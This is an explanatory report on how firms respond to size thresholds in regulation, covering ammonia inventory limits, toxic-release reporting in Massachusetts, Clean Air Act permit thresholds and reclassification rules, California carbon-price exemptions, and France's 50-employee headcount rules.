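The EPA already uses the inventory reports to choose plants to visit. *Chemical Accident Investigation and Inspection* (Wallace and Meyer, 2024) describes a visit to a potato-processing plant in Mars Hill, Maine. The agency chose the plant because it had reported 9,800 pounds of ammonia, 2% below the threshold, and had no risk management plan. About 200 people worked there. The nearest home was next door, and an elementary school was half a mile away.

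The inspectors smelled ammonia in the machinery room and traced it to a valve on a compressor. They left when their meter showed 29 parts per million. Permanently open vents connected that room to a hallway, and drums and a bin blocked the emergency shower. Ammonia vapour tends to rise, but the three detectors were about seven feet from the floor in a room some 40 feet high. Another room held a high-pressure ammonia vessel but had no emergency ventilation. Workers could not reach the main shut-off valves from the floor.

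The Maine potato plant shows that serious hazards can exist at a plant with no risk management plan on file. However, it may have held 9,800 pounds for ordinary reasons, and one inspection cannot show that plants below the threshold are more poorly maintained than those above it. Hancock Foods, a Maine blueberry processor, had kept a plan on file since 1999. Yet inspectors found potentially dangerous conditions there in 2012, and about 300 pounds of ammonia escaped from a refrigeration unit in 2015, according to EHS Today's *No Thrills on Blueberry Hill* (2017).

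A declared figure can also be wrong, as it was at the fruit plant that declared less than 8,000 pounds when its system had contained up to 16,500. Another fruit company, Dovex, paid $98,241 to settle alleged violations at its site in Wenatchee, Washington. EPA (2008) announced that inspectors had found more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia there, the amount at which the planning duties begin. Neither case proves that the operator meant to deceive, but an analyst who plotted declared inventories would have wrongly placed the first plant well below the threshold.

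### The Massachusetts study

Statistics do exist for a different 10,000-pound threshold, in a disclosure law. Since the late 1980s, American factories with at least ten employees have had to publish their releases of each listed toxic chemical in a federal database called the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory must report a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Because the threshold applies to annual use rather than releases, a factory that trims its use of a solvent from 10,200 pounds to 9,900 disappears from the figures for that solvent, even if it releases almost as much as before.

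Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how far this had distorted the figures in Massachusetts. The full working paper, under the name Lori Snyder, is in the EPA workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Massachusetts suited the study because its law requires more reporting than the federal one. Once a factory crosses the federal threshold for any chemical, it must report every listed chemical of which it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year in total. It must report use as well as releases, and if it stops reporting a chemical, the form includes an optional question about the reason.

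Bennear's method had four steps:

1. Find the cases where reporting stopped. Between 1990 and 1999, 1,092 factories filed 23,200 reports on individual chemicals. In 3,758 cases a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next.
2. Sort the stated reasons. Factories answered the optional question in 1,271 cases. In 844 of them, or 66%, they still used the chemical but in amounts below the threshold. They had replaced or eliminated it in only 147.
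3. Predict the missing reasons. A statistical model used the factory's distance from the threshold, its releases, its industry and the year. It put 72% of the unexplained cases in the same "still using it" group.
4. Set limits on the missing releases. The lowest estimate assumes that releases ended when the reports did. The highest assumes that they continued at the last reported level forever. A middle estimate shrinks them each year at the average rate for factories that kept reporting, about 5% for total releases and 20% for releases on site.

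Total releases here include waste that factories sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling.

| Fall in releases | Lowest estimate of missing releases | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 1991–1999 | 53.9% | 36.4% | 30.9% |
| Total, 1990–1999 | 36.7% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| On site, 1990–1999 | 75.7% | 68.2% | 43.1% |

The study's best-known result comes from the top row. In the worst case, factories dropping out of the data account for 23 of the 54 percentage points of decline, or roughly 40%. Reported off-site transfers rose between 1990 and 1991, and if the comparison begins in 1990, almost no decline in total releases remains in the worst case. On-site releases, by contrast, fell by at least 43% under all three assumptions.

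The worst case also depends on the predicted reasons. When Bennear counted only factories that had said they were below the threshold, the share of the decline that could be artificial dropped to 15% for total releases and 17% for on-site releases. The assumption that releases continue unchanged does have some support. In 287 cases, a factory went below the threshold and later returned, and its releases on return were on average 796 pounds higher than in its last report before the drop. However, factories that return may not be typical of those that stay below the threshold for good.

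Missing reports also affected comparisons between factories. Bennear sorted factories into quartiles by their releases, as a regulator might when deciding which to inspect, and concluded that up to 45% of the rankings could be wrong. In the working paper's cross-tabulation, however, only 2,950 of 6,590 rankings (45%) were the same under the lowest and highest estimates. Bennear's figure therefore appears to be the share that did not change, and the share that did would be 55%. Counting only the factories that gave their reasons, Bennear put the error at 25%.

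The errors were concentrated among factories that looked clean. In the worst case, 66% of the factories in the best quartile belonged in a worse one, while only 24% of those in the worst quartile belonged in a better one. A regulator using the data could therefore be fairly confident about which factories polluted most, but much less confident about which polluted least.

### Was it deliberate?

Bennear's study measures how much a threshold damages the data, not whether firms bunch. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project, list the paper as "Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds". The paper's main evidence of strategy is that factories close to the line were more likely to give "below the threshold" as their reason for stopping. But the same pattern would appear if nobody paid attention to the threshold,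 because a factory that uses 10,500 pounds needs only a slightly slow year to end up below 10,000, while one that uses 80,000 would probably have to change its whole process.

A stronger test would compare factories just above the 10,000-pound threshold with factories just above 15,000 or 20,000 pounds, where no legal requirements change. If the first group cut their use more often, the difference would be hard to explain by chance. The Massachusetts use figures would allow this comparison.

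Tom Beierle of the research institute Resources for the Future, who commented on the paper at the EPA workshop, suggested another innocent explanation. Massachusetts explicitly encouraged factories to use less of these chemicals, so a factory that reported a reduction was doing what the state had asked. This encouragement may also have made that answer on the form more attractive than the others.

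When the EPA later lowered its reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds, many more facilities reported, but they added only a modest share of the releases. In 2000, before the change, 1,997 facilities reported releasing 374 million pounds of lead. In 2001, under the new threshold, 8,444 facilities reported 443 million pounds. Facilities that had not reported lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds, or about 8% of the new total. Most of them had presumably always been small users and had not adjusted anything to stay exempt. The EPA estimated the first-year cost of reporting under the lower threshold at $80 million.

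### The general duty clause

Plants below the accident-prevention thresholds still have a legal duty to operate safely. The Clean Air Act's general duty clause, in effect since November 1990, requires anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance to identify the hazards, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release. EPA's *The General Duty Clause* (2020) explains that operators who have reduced their inventory and no longer file a plan remain subject to the clause, which applies to any amount. Switching to an unlisted chemical does not remove the duty either, because the clause has no fixed list, according to EPA's *Which chemicals are covered by the general duty provisions?*

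In 2020 the maximum penalty was $48,192 per day of violation. The EPA has used the clause against ammonia sites with serious problems. EHS Today reports that at a frozen-dessert factory in Connecticut, inspectors found that an ammonia vessel underneath a restaurant had no working pressure relief. At Stavis Seafoods in Boston, an ammonia release killed an employee in March 2016. That September the EPA used the clause to order the company to remove the ammonia and not to refill the system until it had dealt with the dangerous conditions. EHS Today does not give either site's inventory, so these cases illustrate the EPA's powers but provide little evidence about plants that stay just under the threshold.

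The clause gives inspectors little to check in advance. As the EPA explains, it is not a regulation, and nobody can test compliance against a rule or a submitted document. An operator above the threshold who has no plan is plainly in violation, but below it the agency has to argue that the operator overlooked a hazard or failed to take a necessary precaution. Industry codes help settle which precautions are necessary, and Desrosiers points to guidance from the International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration for systems below the thresholds. Even so, Desrosiers finds that plants can struggle to manage their risks without the detailed rules. A conscientious operator can adopt parts of those rules voluntarily, as the Illinois cold store did, but a careless one may not hear from the agency until something goes wrong.

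### Does holding less make people safer?

Avoidance is easiest to defend as a success when the reduction is large. If the Illinois store had needed 80,000 pounds of ammonia and managed with 7,500, the worst possible leak would be more than 90% smaller, and that reduction would not depend on a safety plan working. Beierle similarly noted, in discussing the Massachusetts factories, that advocates of reporting chemical use expect lower use to mean fewer accidents at the plant and on the road.

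A plant that stores less of a chemical but uses the same amount needs more deliveries, which moves part of the risk from the plant to the road. For example, a waterworks that uses 40,000 pounds of chlorine a year and keeps two one-ton cylinders on site would be above the EPA's threshold and could take ten deliveries of 4,000 pounds. With one cylinder, it would be below the threshold but would need twenty deliveries of 2,000 pounds, which means twice as many truck journeys and more hose connections. This matters much less for refrigeration, because the ammonia circulates in a closed system and rarely needs topping up.

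Splitting a chemical between separate stores involves a similar trade-off. If each system has a 1% chance per year of losing its entire contents, one system of 15,000 pounds and two of 7,500 lose the same amount on average, 150 pounds a year. The two small systems leak about twice as often, but each leak is half the size. Neighbours would probably prefer the two small systems, since a small cloud may never reach them. But a leak of either size could kill a mechanic in the machinery room, and having two systems makes a leak about twice as likely. If the owner also drops the safety programme, each system's yearly chance of a leak may rise above 1%.

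Research from the same project as Bennear's suggests that planning duties do have an effect. Stavins and Miller report on 14 states that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, without requiring specific results. Among some 31,000 plants nationwide, those subject to such laws cut their toxic releases by more than the others. This evidence concerns routine pollution, and accidents might respond differently. It also comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, which has reporting thresholds, so the researchers also checked whether plants had begun to report fewer chemicals.

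Whether staying under the threshold makes a plant safer therefore depends heavily on how much chemical the operator removes. A company that redesigns a plant to hold a tenth as much ammonia has probably made it safer, even without a formal accident-prevention programme. But bunching in the strict sense involves plants that would otherwise have been only slightly over the threshold, and these remove the least.

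## Emissions held under Clean Air Act permit thresholds

Air-pollution permits give figures for individual plants on both sides of a threshold, which the ammonia records do not. Under the Clean Air Act, companies need a permit to build or refit an industrial plant, and the permit states how much the plant could emit. Economists have begun to collect and plot these figures. The Act has also led to a thirty-year dispute over whether a plant that drops below a threshold should be released from the duties that apply above it.

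### Major and minor sources

A plant is a *major source* if the amount it could emit in a year reaches a threshold, and a minor source otherwise. For common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and fine particles, the threshold is usually 100 tons. It is 25 tons in some areas whose air falls far short of federal standards, and 10 tons in California's South Coast district, around Los Angeles.

Separate rules cover *hazardous air pollutants*, or air toxics, such as benzene and mercury, which can cause cancer and other serious illness. Under these rules, a plant is major at 10 tons a year of any one pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. Both sets of rules use the numbers 10 and 25 by coincidence, and a plant can be major under one set and minor under the other. The legal term for a plant below the air toxics thresholds is *area source*.

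| Pollutants | Threshold, tons a year | What major status adds |
|---|---|---|
| Common pollutants | 100, or 25 or 10 in some areas with poor air | Tighter technology standards, more frequent permit renewals, more enforcement and, in areas that fail federal air standards, the purchase of offsetting cuts from other plants |
| Air toxics | 10 of one pollutant, or 25 combined | Standards based on the best-performing plants in the industry, and a later review of the remaining health risk |

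The difference in stringency is largest for air toxics. EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) explains that major sources must achieve the greatest feasible reduction in emissions, taking cost into account, which is called maximum achievable control technology (MACT). For area sources, the agency may instead base the standard on what a typical plant in the industry does. The definition of a major source combines all equipment on adjoining land under common control, so an owner cannot turn one major source into two minor ones by putting half the boilers in a subsidiary's name.

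### Potential to emit

The thresholds in these rules apply to a plant's *potential to emit*, the most it could emit in a year given its physical design and any enforceable limits on how it operates. Those limits can cover operating hours, the type or amount of fuel, or the use of pollution-control equipment. A plant that would be a major source at full capacity but accepts limits that bring its potential to emit below the threshold is called a *synthetic minor* source.

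Suppose, for illustration, that a boiler gives off 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full load. A year has 8,760 hours, so its potential is

40 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 175 tons.

This makes the plant a major source, even if the boiler runs for only 2,000 hours a year and emits 40 tons. Any one of the three limits in the table would make the plant a synthetic minor source.

| Limit in the permit | Potential to emit | Actual emissions at 2,000 hours |
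|---|---|---|
| None | 175 tons | 40 tons |
| At most 4,900 hours a year | 98 tons | 40 tons |
| Fuel for at most 4,900 hours at full load | 98 tons | 40 tons |
| Equipment that removes 45% of the pollutant | 96 tons | 22 tons |

The first two limits don't change how this plant runs, since it never ran for 4,900 hours anyway. They are in effect reporting responses, though lawful ones, and they prevent the owner from running the boiler much harder later. Only the control equipment cuts emissions. For a boiler that used to run all year, the limit on hours would be a real and costly response.

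OSHA counts only the ammonia that is in the tank. An air regulator using potential to emit would instead count the tank's full capacity, unless an enforceable limit prevented the owner from filling it. Counting capacity is stricter on firms that run well below it, but the regulator doesn't have to monitor each plant's daily operations. It also makes a synthetic minor's status depend entirely on how the limit is worded.

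### Pile-ups in the permit data

In the slides *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (September 2025), Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker present what they describe as the first plant-level analysis of potential to emit. They assembled permit data on 46,348 facilities in nine states, with 426,968 yearly observations, or about nine per facility. Illinois supplies about half of the data and Louisiana about a fifth. For each plant, they used the pollutant with the highest potential emissions relative to its threshold. This was most often volatile organic compounds (40%), which are vapours from solvents and fuels, followed by particles (24%) and nitrogen oxides (23%).

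Plants cluster just below all three thresholds for common pollutants. The 100-ton threshold applies to 82% of the observations, the 25-ton threshold to 15% and the 10-ton threshold to 2%, so there is much more evidence at 100 tons than at 10. All three thresholds are round numbers, but rounding alone would not explain why the cluster moves from 100 tons to 25 in areas with the lower threshold. The variation between areas therefore helps distinguish a response to the threshold from rounding, as the changes in tax law did in the Pakistani study.

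Major sources also face heavier enforcement. The researchers combined eight items from an EPA compliance database into one index, including compliance evaluations, formal enforcement actions, penalties and high-priority violations. The index was about 0.5 standard deviations higher for major sources (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ). This doesn't show that major sources behave worse, because more frequent inspections find more violations and the index includes compliance certifications, which are partly a product of major status itself. Whatever its cause, the extra attention gives owners a reason to stay below the threshold.

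Consultants and the EPA calculate potential to emit through a unit-by-unit engineering analysis, and Ozaltun and colleagues judge the figure hard but not impossible to manipulate. It can change without any cut in that year's emissions, as one of their sample documents shows. In 2019 ExxonMobil amended a permit for its Baton Rouge chemical complex to remove equipment used in synthetic-rubber production, which had already shut down.

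### The smallest plant that chooses to be major

To explain the pile-up, Ozaltun and colleagues use a model similar to the one for ammonia plants, with two additions. First, a major source pays a higher price for every ton it emits, as well as a fixed cost. The higher price represents the cost of meeting the stricter standards for major sources. Second, plants can reduce their emissions by using part of their capacity for pollution control, as well as by producing less.

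Plants in the model differ in productivity, and those in the middle of the productivity range stop at 100 tons. The smallest plant that chooses to be major has a potential of 123.6 tons, with a standard error of 1.6. As in the ammonia example, there should therefore be no plants just above the threshold, here between 100 and about 124 tons.

Some permits fall in that range. The model accounts for them by assuming that each plant misses its target by a random percentage, with a standard deviation of 7.6%, so a plant aiming at 100 tons usually ends up between 93 and 108. This assumption is convenient statistically but doesn't quite fit how permits work, because applicants see their calculated potential to emit in advance, and few who were aiming at 100 tons would end up at 104 by accident.

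The researchers estimated four unknowns together, choosing the values that make the observed permits most probable. The first two are the edge of the gap and the size of the random error. The third describes how quickly plants become rarer with size. The number with a potential above x tons falls roughly as x to the power −0.517. The fourth compares the two sides of the threshold and implies that there are 0.867 times as many plants at each size above the gap as the pattern below it would predict.

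Those values also show how far the bunching plants have come down. If major status makes every plant shrink to a fraction k of the size it would have as a minor source, the number above any given size falls by a factor of k to the power 0.517. Setting this equal to 0.867 gives

k ≈ 0.76, and 123.6 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 163 tons.

So the plant at the edge of the gap would have had the potential to emit about 163 tons under the rules for minor sources. It is the marginal buncher, equally well off as a major source at 124 tons or a minor source at 100. Every plant that would have been between 100 and 163 tons stays at 100 instead. On these estimates, bunching reduces plants' permitted emissions by up to nearly two-fifths. But the estimates assume that one smooth curve describes plants on both sides of the threshold, and critics of the bunching method dispute assumptions of this kind.

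The cost estimates were still preliminary in September 2025. One slide implies prices of $364 a ton for nitrogen oxides, $1,822 for volatile organic compounds and $2,961 for particles, while the summary gives about $1,000 for volatile organic compounds, with a question mark. The calculation divides the same average payroll, 38 workers at $52,915 each, by the average emissions of each pollutant. Particles therefore look eight times as expensive as nitrogen oxides only because the average plant emits 8 tons of particles and 65 tons of nitrogen oxides.

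The researchers had also planned five policy simulations but were waiting for the Census Bureau to clear the results. Three would treat all plants as minor, all as major, or all as minor with total emissions held constant. The other two would calculate the best fixed cost and the best threshold. Until those results appear, the study shows that the threshold changes what is in plants' permits, but not whether a different rule would be better.

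### Permitted and actual emissions

Potential to emit could bunch below the threshold because plants are cleaner or only because their permits are worded more tightly. To compare these explanations, Ozaltun and colleagues match permits to state inventories of actual emissions. For plants within 20 tons of their threshold, they plot actual emissions, both on their own and as a share of the permitted potential.

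The share of permitted emissions that plants actually emit should jump just below the threshold if plants there lowered their permitted totals without cutting emissions, and stay level if they cut emissions in proportion. The slides present the charts without a conclusion. The plotted shares run from about 0.18 to 0.22, so plants near the threshold emit only about a fifth of what their permits allow.

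A plant that emits far less than its potential can easily get below the threshold on paper. For example, a plant with potential emissions of 110 tons and actual emissions of 22 could accept a limit of 99 and operate exactly as before. Its only cost might be legal and engineering fees.

Even a level share would not show whether accepting a limit changes a plant's emissions, because the plants that accept limits are probably those emitting furthest below their potential. For example, a plant with a potential of 150 tons that emits 20 has a share of 13%. If it accepts a limit of 99 tons, its share rises to 20%, the same as its neighbours', though its emissions have not changed. Comparing the same plants before and after they accept limits would be a better test, and may be possible for many of them with about nine years of data per facility.

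### "Once in, always in"

For air toxics, the dispute is about plants that were already major sources. *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, a regulatory tracker from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), notes that MACT controls often bring a plant's emissions below the 10- and 25-ton thresholds. The plant then emits little enough to qualify as an area source, but only because it is following the rules for major sources.

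In 1995 the EPA decided that a major source could become an area source only until the first date on which it had to comply with a MACT standard. After that date, it was subject to the standard permanently. Brown and Phillips report in *U.S. EPA Restores 2020 Language on Rule Allowing Major Sources to Reclassify* that the agency wanted the reductions to last. The agency conceded that the Act set no deadline for switching. The policy gave owners a strong reason to get below the thresholds before the compliance date and almost none to do so afterwards.

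The EPA proposed to replace the policy in 2007 but never finished the rule. It withdrew the policy in January 2018, reasoning that the Act places no time limit on deciding whether a source is major. In November 2020 it published a rule allowing plants to reclassify at any time. States and environmental groups sued in January 2021.

The two sides had different plants in mind. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the EPA argued in 2020 that the rule would encourage innovation in reducing pollution, while environmental organisations called it a loophole. The following two plants are hypothetical:

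- **A plant emitting 12 tons of one pollutant.** Under the 1995 policy it gains nothing by going lower. Under the 2020 rule it can shed the MACT requirements by cutting to 9 tons, so emissions fall by 3 tons.
- **A plant whose MACT controls have brought it down to 3 tons.** Under the 2020 rule it can accept a limit just below 10 tons, run its controls less often and emit 9 tons. Emissions rise by 6 tons.

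Both kinds of plant end up just under the threshold, so a count of plants by size would not distinguish them. Bunching normally suggests that firms have moved down to get below a threshold, but here some plants may have increased their emissions from a lower level. The total effect depends on how many plants of each kind there are and how much of their new allowance the cleaner ones use. The cleaner plants may also have to meet an area-source standard, which would limit the increase.

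According to Harvard EELP, the EPA estimated that its 2020 rule would increase emissions of air toxics by 919 to 1,258 tons a year, about what 37 to 50 plants would emit at the full 25-ton threshold. The agency expected this net increase even though it argued that the rule would encourage some plants to clean up. Tonnage is a crude guide to harm, since a ton of mercury is far more dangerous than a ton of most solvents.

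EPA changed direction under the next administration. Its proposed *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2023) would have let plants reclassify only with safeguards against higher emissions. In general, a plant would have had to keep its existing controls or install others that the permitting authority approved as equally protective. The proposal would also have applied to plants that had reclassified since January 2018. Under it, the first plant above could still have reclassified by cutting its emissions to 9 tons, but the second could not have raised its emissions back up from 3 tons.

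The proposal also required that any limit used to reclassify be *federally enforceable*, meaning that the EPA and private citizens could enforce it in federal court. The current definition of potential to emit requires only that a limit be enforceable. A limit that only a state agency can enforce may be weaker if the agency is understaffed or reluctant to act against a large employer.

The final rule of September 2024 was much narrower. It covered seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including mercury and dioxins. The Act requires the EPA to ensure that the sources of at least 90% of each pollutant's emissions remain subject to strict standards, and the agency concluded that it could not let those sources leave the standards. It put off the general safeguards for further study, but wrote in its 2024 notice that it was still concerned about plants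 reclassifying and then emitting more.

Congress repealed even this limited rule. The Senate passed the resolution on 1 May 2025, the House passed it on 22 May, and President Trump signed it on 20 June. EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) restored the 2020 wording, effective 2 January 2026. The agency estimated that the change would save industry $65.5 million a year, but the notice contains no estimate of the change in emissions.

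Several lawsuits followed these changes:

| Case | What it concerns | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Communities Against Toxics and State of California v. EPA | The 2020 rule | Awaiting a decision |
| A separate case split off from those two in November 2025 | The definition of potential to emit | On hold |
| Sierra Club v. EPA | A 2015 finding that the EPA had met the 90% requirement, which the group says the repeal reopened | On hold until the court decides the challenge to the 2020 rule |
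| Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA | The 2024 rule | Dismissed in February 2026 at the challengers' request |

Better evidence on emissions should be obtainable. Since January 2021, each plant that reclassifies has had to send the EPA an electronic notice with its address, the standard it is leaving and the date, and the agency publishes these notices. An analyst could match the notices to emissions inventories to count how many plants cut their emissions to reach the threshold and how many increased them afterwards.

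### Exemptions from carbon pricing

Governments elsewhere also exempt small emitters, particularly from carbon prices. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) lists thresholds of 2,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the United Kingdom, 5,000 in Beijing, 25,000 in Quebec, Chile and Singapore, and 100,000 in Alberta and Mexico. Oumarou measured how emitters responded to the threshold in California, which is also 25,000 tonnes.

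California's scheme requires large emitters to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. According to Oumarou, a firm above 25,000 tonnes pays for all its emissions, including the first 25,000. The average auction price rose from $10 to $22 over the period studied, so the cost of crossing the threshold would have risen from about $250,000 a year to $550,000. This notch is much larger than the $30,000 one in the ammonia example.

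The study used the state's reports on individual facilities from 2008 to 2021 and compared the distribution of emissions in 2011, before the scheme, with that in 2013. By 2013, a cluster of facilities had appeared just below 25,000 tonnes, with a drop at the threshold. When Oumarou kept only facilities that were already in the 2011 data, the cluster disappeared. Oumarou's explanation is that existing firms would find it expensive to replace their technology, while new ones can choose equipment that keeps them exempt. The owners of the Illinois cold store were in the same position as these new firms, since they chose its refrigeration system before it was built.

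A formal test found a significant break at the threshold in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, and none before the scheme began. The break was not significant in 2013, the year shown in the main chart. For the original facilities alone, it was significant only in 2017 and 2021.

The word "new" may also be misleading, because a facility that first appears in the data after 2011 could be newly built or an old one that has just begun to report. The share of firms below the threshold rose by more than ten percentage points in 2012 alone, which seems fast for new construction. If many small emitters started reporting that year, part of the apparent response would be a change in which firms report. The later pile-ups are harder to explain this way.

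The exemption covers many firms but little pollution. On average, about 40% of firms were below the threshold, and together they produced 1.12% of the emissions. By 2020 these shares had risen to about 50% and 1.5%. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a small share of emissions means a small share of the harm. This is not true of air toxics, because a plant with a tiny share of national emissions may be the main source of risk for people living nearby.

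Oumarou also built a model of the state's economy to estimate the exemption's economic cost. In the model, ending the exemption raises output by 0.05% when the carbon price is adjusted to keep total emissions the same. The productivity gain is given as 0.2% in the abstract but 0.02% in the discussion of results. The model fits the emissions data poorly. In the model, 3.7% of firms are below the threshold and the largest fifth of emitters produce 44% of emissions, while the actual figures are about 40% and 92%. The evidence for the economic gain is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the pile-up.

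## Headcounts, turnover and splitting a business

Labour and tax laws usually measure the size of a business by its employees or its sales. An owner can adjust these numbers more easily than the tonnage in a permit. A workforce changes from week to week, laws differ in how they count part-time staff, and a group can move people or sales between its companies without changing what it does. France's 50-employee threshold is a well-studied case, and economists disagree about whether firms there actually stop hiring at 49.

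### France's 50-employee threshold

In the 2000s, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget and paid hours), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. It also had to send the government detailed monthly reports on its labour contracts, and dismissing ten or more workers at once became more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012, revised 2016) estimated the cost of these duties in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. They used the tax returns of about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. Far more firms had 49 employees than 50. Headcount was unchanged a year later at 12% of firms with 49 employees, 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

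The method resembles the one behind the air-permit estimates. Firms become rarer with size in a regular way, which appears as a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. A cost for every worker would make all firms above the threshold smaller, so the line would continue at a lower level. The size of that drop reveals the cost per worker:

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)).

Here T is the number of firms at each size above the gap as a fraction of what the lower part of the line predicts, and τ is 1 plus the extra cost per worker. The slope of the line, β, is about 1.8. θ is the percentage by which output rises when a firm hires 1% more workers. The study uses a value of 0.8, taken from earlier research. It estimates τ at 1.023, so the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. This implies a T of about 0.91, or 9% fewer firms than the line predicts. The result depends heavily on θ. If θ is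 0.5, the implied tax is 5.9%, and if θ is 0.9, it is 0.7%.

The gap ends at about 59 employees. In the model, a firm of that size would have had about 66 employees without the duties and at the same wages, so every firm that would have had between 50 and 66 stops at 49.

The estimated fixed cost was negative, at minus 94% of one worker's annual wage, which surprised the researchers. Fewer firms stop at 49 employees than a 2.3% tax should produce. The researchers suggest that collecting staff records for the government may also help managers run the firm. Adding the tax and the fixed cost gives a total cost at 50 employees of about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or €6,700 a year.

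Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cause a loss of 1.3% of GDP if wages can fall freely to offset them. Lost output accounts for only 0.02 percentage points of this, and the rest is what firms spend on compliance. The researchers count this spending as pure waste because workers at firms just above the threshold do not accept lower pay in return for the extra protections, and so presumably place little value on them. If wages can make only 70% of the adjustment, which the researchers consider realistic for France, the loss rises to 3.4% of GDP, mainly because about 140,000 jobs are lost.

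### Declared and actual headcounts

These figures come from headcounts that employers enter on their own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked those headcounts against social security records, which list each employee's dates of work and hours. The pile-up at 49 disappeared when they recalculated every firm's headcount using the tax form's definition, the average number of staff on the last day of each quarter.

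Honest error is common on these forms. Only 10 to 20% of firms declared exactly the recalculated number, and even well below the threshold about half declared too few. But the share declaring too few rose to about 70% around 50 employees. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, under-reporting by two jumped among those with 51, and so on, with each error bringing the declared figure to 49. This pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

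The researchers tested whether the declared pile-up is real and errors in the social security records blur it. If so, some firms that really had 49 employees would appear in those records with 48, and apparent over-reporting by one employee would jump at that size. They found no such jump.

Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much. Lying to the French tax or social security authorities can lead to fines and prison, and in 2009 France employed 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. According to Askenazy and colleagues, however, the headcount on the tax form generally has no effect on the tax due, so a false figure brings no penalty and tax inspectors have no reason to check it. By contrast, an employer who leaves workers out of payroll declarations risks heavy fines, partly in proportion to the amount omitted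 and partly for each missing line, according to the policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022).

The legal requirement for a works council depends on full-time equivalents, which weight part-time staff by their hours. The headcount declared on tax forms has no legal force here, but it seems to matter a great deal in practice. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reaches 50, but does not jump when the recalculated number of full-time equivalents reaches 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had not reported holding a works council election.

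Askenazy and colleagues attribute this to differences in who can see each number. The declared headcount appears on public websites, where a union looking for firms without a works council can find it. Calculating the legal count requires contract details that only the employer holds, and the only outsider entitled to see them all is an auditor appointed by the works council. Labour inspectors could demand the records, but the researchers found no sign in thousands of pages of inspectorate reports that inspectors used the records to check firms' sizes.

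### What this does to the cost estimates

If many of the firms that declare 49 employees really have more, the pile-up is much weaker evidence of lost growth. In the payroll records, firms that declared 49 later grew as much as those that declared more than 50. Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms with 50 to 54 actual employees and found no noticeable difference in later growth between those that declared fewer than 50 and the rest. The under-reporters had been growing much faster beforehand, so the comparison does not prove that the threshold had no effect on them. Ten years later they were almost as likely as the others to declare 50 or more, which suggests that under-reporting mostly delays the duties that come with the threshold.

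This does not invalidate the 2.3% estimate, which comes mainly from the lower level of the line rather than from the pile-up. Garicano and colleagues obtained similar results when they repeated the analysis with payroll data. Firms falsely claiming 49 employees could explain a shortage of firms with 55 or 65, but this is unlikely to explain a shortage of firms with 300. The weakness, as with the air permits, is the assumption that a single line would fit firms of all sizes without the law. A slight natural bend in that line could look like a 9% drop.

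There is also some evidence that firms really do limit their staff. Garicano and colleagues found that investment per worker and hours per worker rise just below 50 employees, as expected if firms are making do with fewer people. But understating headcount would also raise measured investment per worker, because it makes the denominator too small. Research that sorts firms by declared size has the same problem. A summary published by the Cato Institute describes a sharp fall in the share of innovative firms just below 50 employees and interprets it as reluctance to grow. But the underlying research measured size only with tax-return headcounts, so some firms recorded at 49 probably had more employees.

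Profits also indicate the cost of crossing the threshold. Firms declaring 40 to 49 employees earned about €6,400 per employee a year, and those above the threshold about €5,300, a difference of some €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, but their figure for works councils appears to be wrong. They put the councils' budget, 0.2% of the wage bill, at €29,000. With average pay near €29,000, the wage bill for 50 employees is about €1.45 million, and 0.2% of that is €2,900. With this correction, the two duties explain roughly €30,000, a little over half of the difference.

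The profit gap is far larger than the €6,700 that Garicano and colleagues' estimates imply at 50 employees, so Askenazy and colleagues have not shown that the duties are cheap for firms that comply. But much of the money goes to employees, and a transfer from owners to staff is not a loss to the economy in the way that wasted paperwork is. Many firms above the threshold don't comply, so applying one cost to all of them is risky. The person filling in the form may also have personal reasons to avoid a works council, such as keeping sole control, that have little to do with the firm's costs.

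### Inspectors and India's ten-worker threshold

French firms could under-report because hardly anyone checked. In India, inspectors may be a large part of what firms want to avoid. Indian businesses with ten or more workers must register with the government, meet workplace-safety rules, pay social insurance contributions and give departing staff lump sums called gratuities. *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption* (Amirapu and Gechter, 2020) measures how businesses respond to this threshold, using the 2005 Economic Census, which covers almost 42 million non-farm establishments of all sizes.

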